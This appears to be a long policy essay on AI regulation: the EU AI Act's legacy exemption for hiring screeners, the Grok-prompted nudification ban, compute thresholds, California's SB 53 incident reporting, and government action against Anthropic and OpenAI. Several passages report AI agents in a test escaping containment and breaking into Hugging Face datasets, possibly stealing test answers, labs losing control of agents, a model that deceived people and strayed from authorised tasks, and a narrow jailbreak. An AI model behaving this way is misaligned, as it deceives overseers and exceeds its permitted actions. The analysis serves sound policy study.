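Suppose two companies sell hiring screeners with the same design and training data, but company A starts selling in November 2027 and company B in January 2028. A qualified applicant could be screened by both products in the same week. The AI Act requires company B, but not company A, to check its data for bias, keep records and design the product so that a person can oversee it. Ordinary discrimination and data protection law still applies to both.

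According to a recital in the Omnibus, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read the law, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a "type and model" went on sale, not on when an employer buys a copy. Company A could therefore sell its screener to a new employer in 2029, after the deadline, and remain exempt, as long as the design stayed the same. A different product, such as company B's, has to meet the requirements.

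The Omnibus also made the exemption larger. The old cut-off was 2 August 2026, but Article 111 now refers to the date when the high-risk duties begin, so the cut-off moved with them. A private employer's screener that first went on sale in early 2027 would have had to comply under the old text but may never have to under the new one.

Article 111 treats other kinds of older AI quite differently:

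| AI already on the market | When it must comply |
|---|---|
| Systems that do something the Act bans | As soon as the ban applies |
| Generative AI sold before August 2026, for the duty to mark its output | 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Parts of certain large EU databases | 31 December 2030 |
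| Other high-risk systems, such as a private employer's screener | Only if the design changes significantly |

Only the last group has no deadline. Before the Omnibus passed, the law firm Hogan Lovells called this a loophole, because product safety law normally sets a later date by which older products must comply or leave the market.

*Recital 177*, on the European Commission's website explaining the Act, gives the reasons for the exemption. Legislators wanted to give companies legal certainty and time to adapt, and to avoid interrupting the use of systems people rely on. These are good reasons for a grace period, but they don't explain why a private company needs an indefinite exemption when a benefits office has to comply by 2030.

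For anyone who holds the environment view, this is nearly backwards, because the law places the fewest requirements on the systems that have been in place longest, which employers, workers and applicants have adapted to most. The exemption also adds to lock-in. Company A has fewer compliance costs and can undercut company B, so employers have another reason to stay with the older product.

### When does an update end the exemption?

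The exemption's effect will depend on what counts as a significant change, because companies update software often. According to Recital 177, the term is equivalent in substance to "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or alters its intended purpose.

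CERRE, whose research series has the support or input of companies including Apple and Microsoft, illustrates the problem with a retailer that buys a screener for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of candidates' videos, that is likely to be a substantial modification. The paper treats four smaller changes as uncertain:

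- The retailer uses the screener for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the screener on the past year's applications.
- It changes how the screener weighs different qualities and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one.

Any of these could change who gets an interview. In CERRE's view, much depends on how broadly the provider described the system in its first assessment, because the provider can later make the changes it anticipated there without repeating the assessment.

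An exempt system may never have had a conformity assessment, so there may be nothing to compare the updated version with. In *Special regime for high-risk AI legacy systems*, the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte advises companies to document a system's design before the cut-off and control changes carefully afterwards. That is sensible advice for a company, but a vendor that discovers its screener is unfair to women might put off a thorough repair, since rebuilding the model could end the exemption. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on modifications, and it could remove this incentive by saying that correcting bias doesn't count as a modification that ends the exemption.

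The rule is harder to apply to systems that keep learning after release. A screener might, for example, adjust its scores according to which candidates recruiters go on to interview. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, such changes are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and evaluated them in the conformity assessment. This could work for a new product. The provider might, for example, limit how far apart the success rates of men and women may drift, and test what happens near that limit.

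An older screener without a conformity assessment can't meet that condition. One reading is that every adjustment counts as a change, so a learning system would lose its exemption soon after December 2027. Another is that the ability to learn was part of the original design, so the design never changes, and a screener could still be exempt in 2032 even if it judged applicants quite differently from the version employers bought in 2027. The second reading is closer to the words of Article 111, which refers to changes in "design", but it would defeat much of the purpose of the requirements.

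Coté and Aires argue in *Futurity as Infrastructure* that the problem goes beyond hiring and that the Act "regulates static systems rather than recursive ones". In a recursive system, people's use produces data, the company uses that data to change the system, and the changes affect what people do next. Their main example is Google, where one person's clicks can improve a recommendation model, a language model and a moderation system at the same time, so it is difficult to say which product the person has helped to change. Coté and Aires propose audits throughout a system's life and a right to contest the reuse of one's data.

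Their description of the Act is a little too harsh, since providers of high-risk systems must monitor them after sale and report serious incidents. But those duties don't cover exempt learning systems or most of Google's products, which are not on the high-risk list.

### From Grok to a ban

The Omnibus also contains a new ban, which lawmakers wrote because people on X had used Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to make sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December 2025 and 9 January 2026. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The New York Times (2026) made a more conservative estimate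 of 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

The European Parliament proposed a ban in March and reached a political agreement with the member states on 7 May, which the Commission announced in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). That was almost 11 months after 9 January, the last day in the sample. Lawmakers took about four months to agree on the ban and nearly three more to complete the legislation, and they gave companies a little over four months to prepare.

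That is fast for the EU, and it was possible partly because a suitable bill was already under discussion. The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act, before the Grok images appeared. In comments to the Council of the European Union, Belgium supported a Spanish proposal for a new ban but added that it should not hold up the rest of the bill. If the scandal had broken a year later, lawmakers would probably have had to start a new bill, and victims would have waited longer.

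The harm fell on the people in the pictures, most of them women. The Omnibus describes such images as sexual violence and refers to lasting psychological damage. Once other people have copied an image, no later law can stop it from having spread. But the estimates cover only the worst days, so multiplying them by 11 months would overstate the total. X blocked Grok from undressing real people after the outcry, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). The company's decision therefore stopped much of this abuse long before the ban applied, though other tools remained available.

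Some existing laws were also available in the meantime. Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations into whether the images broke their laws. The Omnibus notes that making such images may also violate criminal law in Europe, and that victims keep any remedies they have under national law. The ban adds a duty on whoever supplies the tool.

A provider breaks the new rule by selling a system meant for making sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or for making child sexual abuse material. It also does so if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent them, such as filtering requests and acting on reports of misuse. Grok would presumably fall under this second part, since people also use it for many other things. Anyone who deliberately uses an AI system to make such images also breaks the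 rule. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

The ban would not have covered all the images behind the scandal. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted photorealistic pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. The ban on images of adults covers exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, and the Omnibus explicitly excludes partial nudity that shows neither. If someone used Grok to put a colleague in a bikini without her consent, the picture could be among the 3 million and still fall outside the ban. Lawmakers presumably drew the ban more narrowly because they had to justify restricting free expression.

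This episode shows both the advantage and the drawback of waiting. The drafters could write exceptions for medical images and deal with users who get round safeguards because they knew in detail how people had abused the technology. But the abuse was foreseeable. The New York Times compared Grok's output with collections of sexual deepfakes already on other websites, so lawmakers could have acted on the smaller harm before a large platform made such abuse so easy. Even now, enforcement is incomplete. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

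### Feeds, chatbots and hiring in other laws

The EU regulates ordinary feed rankers mainly through the Digital Services Act, and they are not on the AI Act's high-risk list. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create, including effects on public debate, elections and mental wellbeing, and to undergo independent audits. Under the Omnibus, these assessments are also the first step in judging any AI system built into such a platform, and the Commission supervises both.

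Of these laws, this one comes closest to the environment view because it covers effects on society as well as on individual users. Its weakness is that platforms assess themselves, and even an honest platform would struggle to measure effects that everyone shares.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, give users the right to switch off personalised recommendations. The Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. The experiments on X suggest that this choice has limited value, since people who left the algorithmic feed did not become less conservative. Switching feeds also doesn't stop politicians and journalists from writing posts to suit the algorithm. China's rules go further for delivery workers, requiring platforms to protect their rights when software assigns orders and working hours.

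Governments have written more specific rules for chatbots. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the AI Act's transparency duties started on time on 2 August 2026, so a chatbot in the EU must tell people that it isn't human. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The companies must also remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed that humanlike chatbots remind all users to take a break after two hours, and that a person take over the conversation if a user threatens suicide.

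These rules address a real problem, because many people in distress talk to chatbots. But they target emergencies and long sessions. A few minutes of flattery can make someone less willing to apologise to a friend, and a reminder that the chatbot is a machine is unlikely to prevent that.

Colorado's AI Act, which the state also delayed, treats hiring much as the EU's high-risk rules do. States remain the main source of AI law in the United States. Migineishvili and colleagues report that states had enacted more than 131 AI laws by 2024, up from one in 2016. Congress rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

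### Is existing law enough?

Given these delays and exemptions, one option is to rely on existing laws, which is broadly ITIF's position. The case for it is better than critics sometimes allow. Discrimination, fraud and negligence are illegal whatever technology is involved. A court can decide whether an employer rejected people because of their age without defining AI, and it can look at what happened instead of guessing what might.

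Older laws also avoid the problem with Article 111. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act applies equally to a hiring screener from 2019 and one from 2028, so a vendor can't escape it by leaving the design unchanged. Derek Mobley's lawsuit was already three years old when the EU postponed its rules on hiring software.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is testing how far such law extends. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI as part of a consumer protection inquiry that began that summer. The FTC reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. It then sought testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios, and Anthropic warned that the inquiry might be costly and force it to design its models differently.

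The agency didn't need a new AI law for this, because it already has the power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. The inquiry shows that this power extends to the most advanced AI companies and that at least one of them takes it seriously. It doesn't yet show that the power can fix problems, since a subpoena is only a demand for evidence.

If a company exaggerates its safeguards, the FTC can treat that as a familiar case of deception. If the company describes a risky product honestly, the agency has to show that the product is unfair. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, this means it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. The test suits a chatbot that endangers its users. It suits hiring software less well, because the vendor's customers are employers but the software may harm applicants, and it hardly fits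 a gradual change in how citizens treat one another.

Existing law also depends on evidence that people often can't get. The Commission's main argument for the AI Act is that it may be impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to prove. The Mobley case shows this difficulty. Requiring companies to keep logs and documentation would make existing laws work better, so anyone who relies on those laws has a reason to support such requirements.

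For the environment view, the most important reply is that case-by-case enforcement misses changes in the surroundings people share. A court can compensate an applicant rejected by a biased AI screener, but it isn't set up to consider what happens when most employers in a region use the same screener and the same people can't get an interview anywhere. A class action comes closer to addressing this, but it still needs a defendant who broke the law, and there may be none if each employer acted lawfully.

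Policymakers also seem to think in terms of separate cases. Migineishvili and colleagues found that the US state committees mostly described isolated risks, whereas researchers more often stressed how risks arise from a technology and its social setting together. Writing rules in advance doesn't solve this by itself. The same paper cites the criticism that preventive risk regulation tends to take a technology's adoption for granted and overlook harms that are hard to quantify.

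The AI Act has a version of this weakness, because it assesses products one at a time. CERRE describes an imaginary hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates how risky an operation will be for each patient. The second uses that estimate to advise on anaesthetic, and the third uses it to decide how readily to raise the alarm if the patient gets worse afterwards. The fourth allocates beds, partly based on the third system's warnings.

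The first vendor then releases a routine update, planned in its conformity assessment, that makes its system more accurate for elderly patients. Patients' risk scores now mean something slightly different, and the alarm may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. None of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification. Someone would have to test all four together in the hospital after the update to find the fault.

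## How does the law prepare for capabilities that do not yet exist?

Lawmakers can't write a precise safety test for an ability that no AI system has shown. The EU's rules on hiring software address a known use and a known harm, but lawmakers preparing for more capable AI have neither. They use compute thresholds to identify the models worth watching. Conditional commitments specify in advance what a developer will do if a dangerous ability appears, and disclosure duties require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

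Lawmakers wrote these rules with future models in mind, but the rules now apply to products in wide use. When the US government made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the system as "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that some risks that were hypothetical when California passed its frontier AI law in September 2025, such as models getting into outside databases without permission, are now documented.

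### Thresholds based on training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in its training data. By this estimate, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

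The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The provider may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also apply the label to a model below that threshold, for instance because of its test results or number of users.

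The same model would fall outside California's Senate Bill 53, which covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the law's duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). In October 2025, outside analysts thought that only a few models exceeded the compute threshold, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

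New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with Senate Bill 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The table compares the European rules with the two older state laws.

| | EU systemic-risk rules | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
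| Revenue test | None | Over $500 million for most duties | Over $500 million for most duties |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

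The revenue test spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but a start-up could spend investors' money on an enormous training run before it has sold much. SB 53 would still require it to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its model, but it wouldn't need a safety framework, and the law's fines apply only to large developers. California's legislators foresaw part of this problem and wrote into the law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need more legislation.

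### Does compute still track capability?

Regulators favor compute thresholds because a developer can calculate training compute before training starts, whereas tests of the finished model have to wait until training ends. A threshold also leaves regulators with only a small number of companies to supervise.

Safety depends on what a model can do, and the amount of computing used to train it is becoming a less reliable guide to that. LawAI gives three reasons why a model below a computing threshold might still deserve attention. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. They can train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation). They can also let a model use more computing on each question after training (inference scaling). METR's view that growth in computing power can't explain Anthropic's recent speed-up is consistent with this, though its evidence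 isn't public.

Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A dangerous ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2025 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2027, which is below California's threshold but above the EU's. By 2029 it would take about 6 × 10²⁴, below both. Developers would also keep building larger models, and many of those above the thresholds might be harmless by the standards of the day. LawAI expects that a threshold could easily cover too much and too little at once.

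The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed another weakness of relying on training compute. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and that the researchers had switched off the software that normally blocks risky hacking requests. Neither switching off safeguards nor running hundreds of cooperating copies changes a model's training compute. SB 53 counts the computing used for later fine-tuning, so a company can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages, but it doesn't count anything that happens once the model is in use.

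Compute is still a reasonable way to find the companies that a regulator should watch, because the developers of the most capable models also tend to use the most computing power, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is. Any fixed compute threshold will also need regular revision. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change the law.

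### Conditional commitments

A conditional commitment links a safeguard to a test result instead of a date or a number of operations. Someone writing one has to do four things:

1. Name a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon.
2. Choose a test, and decide which result counts as a warning.
3. Specify the safeguards that a model with that result must have.
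4. Decide what happens if the safeguards aren't ready.

If-then rules are attractive because nobody has to predict when a capability will arrive. If it never does, nobody has to apply the safeguards. The rules also answer much of Nordmann's complaint about speculative ethics, because they require safeguards only after a test confirms that the capability exists.

AI companies wrote the first of these commitments for themselves. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics criticized this change in a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

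There is a serious argument for Anthropic's decision. If one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, less careful companies will build the most capable models. But competition was always the most likely reason for safeguards to fall behind, so Anthropic gave up the promise in the circumstances where it seemed most useful. Other companies have retreated too. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, which regularly assesses nine leading AI companies, has warned that many of them are quietly weakening their safety commitments.

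OpenAI's decision in September is better evidence for such commitments, because the company held back a finished product despite heavy commercial pressure. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

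However, it was a much smaller sacrifice than a pause in training. The delay lasted weeks, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company also set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. The episode shows that a company will sometimes keep such a promise when the sacrifice is manageable, but it is hard to infer what OpenAI would do if the next model also failed and a rival was about to overtake it.

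California's SB 53 gives private commitments some legal force. A large developer has to publish a framework explaining how it identifies dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it applies, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. But the state doesn't set the capabilities, the tests or the safeguards, and the company may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California therefore can't punish a company for openly withdrawing a promise to pause.

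This arrangement gives a cautious company a reason to keep its promises vague, because a specific promise is easier to break. The $1 million fine is also small, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be liable. The European rules are stricter on paper, since providers must assess and reduce systemic risks whatever they have promised.

Conditional commitments also depend on testing, which can be dangerous. In July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, as a company with such a commitment must, with safeguards removed to see how much the models could do. A commitment starts too late if it covers what must happen after a worrying result but not how to contain the model during the test.

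Governments have made few binding promises to one another about future AI capabilities. The latest voluntary effort is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign, so a signatory that delays a model still has no assurance that its main competitors will do the same.

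### Reporting incidents

Disclosure laws impose less on developers than a ban or a licensing requirement would. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. All frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law also protects employees responsible for managing these risks if they report serious dangers to the authorities.

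The Hugging Face break-in was an obvious reason for such a report, but a state official told a legislative hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local (2026).

The reason lies in the definition of an incident, which the laws of California, New York and Illinois share. It has four categories, and three of them require actual harm:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
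- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 counts a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision as a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In the attack at Hugging Face, the agents got into five customer datasets. This was the sort of event legislators had in mind, but it was far too small to meet either threshold.

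Arnold and Llerena consider whether the break-in might fit the fourth category. The agents may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers. The test was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests might not apply. The hardest part would be showing that an incident that did so little damage demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They object that officials often can't judge this without the information that a report is supposed to provide.

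That objection is convincing, because a reporting law is most useful when officials learn of near misses through it. They will hear about a disaster with 50 victims anyway. The Office of Emergency Services fairly replies that legislators never intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Too many trivial reports could make the important ones harder to notice. But a report under SB 53 needs only the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, so a lower threshold would add little work for developers.

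The public learned the details because OpenAI chose to release them. It let outside investigators review only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

One duty in SB 53 applies to models still inside the laboratory. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Officials must keep these summaries confidential, and the law exempts them from public records requests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

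OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it within weeks of the break-in becoming public, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, his earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. It would have required annual audits by outsiders and a means of shutting a model down. Eight members of Congress from California had urged Newsom to reject it, calling its concerns "hypothetical". Wiener has been proved right about the kind of danger, but it is much less certain that his bill would have prevented the attack. Auditors checking once a year might easily have missed a fault in one test environment. The stronger argument for the bill is that an auditor appointed by law could have investigated afterwards without accepting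 OpenAI's conditions.

### Is gathering evidence first too slow?

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a response to the evidence dilemma. Ziosi describes an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and government bodies check their claims. The evidence this produces should help legislators write better rules. On this view, SB 53 is a first step, and California still has to build the pool of independent evaluators who would do the checking.

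Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the same sequence in an early 2026 essay. He wanted transparency laws first and more binding rules once there was evidence to support them, partly because overly prescriptive laws can turn into "safety theater". In Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Shakeel Hashim replied that this plan doesn't fit Amodei's forecast that "powerful AI" was one or two years away. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and California didn't pass even a light transparency law until September 2025. Hashim asked why anyone should expect legislators to produce much stricter rules in under a year.

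The timetable in SB 53 strengthens his point. The state's first annual report on safety incidents, which will be anonymised, isn't due until 1 January 2027. If Amodei's forecast is right, legislators would begin reading the evidence at about the time the dangerous systems arrive. The report may also contain very little if no company has had to report an incident.

Two things count against Hashim's argument. The second law of a given kind usually passes faster than the first, and New York and Illinois both acted within a year of SB 53. A dramatic incident can also change positions faster than a report can, as OpenAI's request in August shows. But New York and Illinois copied California's definition of an incident, including its gaps, so legislators spread the law before they had learned much from it. Hashim's criticism seems right for anyone who shares Amodei's forecast, though someone who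 expects the important changes to take decades can accept the slower sequence.

Anthropic now asks for more than transparency. In its June statement, it wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process set out in law.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic made that request because the government had just blocked one of its deployments without any such process. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the company received a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed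 the letter came from the Commerce Department.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this found a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find.

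Anthropic distinguishes a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks a little information in particular circumstances, from a universal one, which unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that every company's safeguards have narrow ones. It argues that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall, no company could release a frontier model. Anthropic had a lot of money at stake and the government hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was an overreaction. Either way, a law would have to settle how resistant a model's safeguards must be, given that none are perfect.

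The government eased its restrictions in stages. After two weeks it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The two sides therefore negotiated new safeguards after the withdrawal that a prepared rule could have specified before the launch.

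Weyl, Evans and White (2026), in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, take the episode as a sign that AI is advancing far faster than the institutions meant to govern it. But officials acted very quickly here. They lacked a public standard for when to act and a legal tool that fitted the problem. Export controls sort people by nationality, which has little to do with whether a jailbreak is dangerous. The order lasted less than three weeks but left a lasting burden. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need internal controls to check users' nationality.

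### California's suit against OpenAI

California also responded to the break-in with laws not written for AI. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known kinds of weakness and too little oversight. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

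The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Few outsiders could have predicted what the agents did, but an engineer can see that a test environment could leak, and that someone should be watching it, without knowing why agents might leave it. If the court accepts this reasoning, developers will have a duty to prepare for dangerous behaviour they can't describe in advance.

The case also shows how many incidents went undisclosed under the reporting rules. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state obtained the larger number through an investigation that began in September. Bonta says OpenAI is still withholding details of the incidents.

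OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. Other companies' failures suggest that suing one developer at a time is a slow way to set a standard for all of them, though they don't excuse OpenAI's.

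The penalties may matter less than the court's orders. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, though a court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it wants a judge to order changes in how the company operates.

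Such an order would apply to tests of models that OpenAI hasn't built yet. The complaint says that safeguards are needed to protect the public now and to avoid exposing it to greater risks later. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, so the company must now defend in court its testing of future models as well as a product already in daily use.

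## Can the same measures serve both aims?

If today's AI harms were early stages of a future catastrophe, governments could serve both aims by reducing those harms, and much of the dispute over priorities would disappear. Some researchers believe the two are linked in this way, but they disagree about how.

### Small harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes between decisive and accumulative risks. Decisive risk is the familiar kind, in which a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking control, destroys humanity or its prospects. Accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller AI harms weaken society over time until some further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Climate change builds up in a similar way, from emissions that each seem minor.

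Her illustration is set in 2040. Convincing fakes have made people distrust what they see and hear, criminals have hacked poorly secured household devices, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe official information riot, and governments are too busy with domestic problems to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

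Kasirzadeh's scenario needs a serious future capability as well as a build-up of present harms. She writes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a society that has become fragile enough, but her scenario involves an attack on the power grids of three continents, which is not modest. Some present harms also add much more to this fragility than others. Fraud and fake news plausibly make it harder for a society to cope with a blackout, but it is hard to see how a hiring screener that underrates Black men would. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. A government that cared only about catastrophe might do nothing for applicants like Derek Mobley, so the case for protecting them has to rest on the harm they suffer.

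She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is an awkward example, though, because those economies recovered. She also addresses the objection that nobody could track so many interacting harms, replying that the complexity is a reason to build systems that monitor for critical thresholds. She leaves others to work out the thresholds, so a regulator who accepted her argument still couldn't tell how close a country was to collapse.

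Even on her account, the two kinds of risk need different institutions. She would address decisive risks with central controls on advanced AI development, similar to those on nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants separate bodies to watch each sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for weaknesses across the banking system.

### How people could lose the means to steer

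In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a different ending, in which institutions slowly stop serving people but society doesn't collapse. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument in *Who's in Charge?*, writing that as AI takes over people's roles in the economy and culture, people become less able to keep those systems in line with human values. Governments and companies have had to pay attention to people partly because they needed them.

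Taxes are one example. The government of an imaginary country collects 100 a year: 60 from people's pay, 10 from AI companies and 30 from other sources.

1. Employers replace staff with AI because it costs less. Each decision makes sense by itself, and customers enjoy lower prices.
2. After 15 years, taxes on pay bring in only 20, while AI companies pay 50.
3. Workers lose influence. A year-long strike by a tenth of them would once have cost the government 6, but now costs it 2. If AI companies threatened to move half their business abroad, the government would once have risked losing 5, but now risks 25. Ministers who want to keep hospitals open listen to the companies more, without anyone bribing them.
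4. The government automates its own offices, so fewer officials are in a position to question an unfair order.
5. Voters elect a party that promises to reverse all this. The party discovers that half its revenue depends on the AI companies and that hardly anyone still knows how to run the benefits office without the software.

People can still vote at the end of this story, but their votes achieve less. No AI system in it has goals of its own, and it requires no sudden jump in capabilities. The fourth step also has a precedent, since the Dutch officials who reviewed benefit claims didn't know why the risk model had selected those claims.

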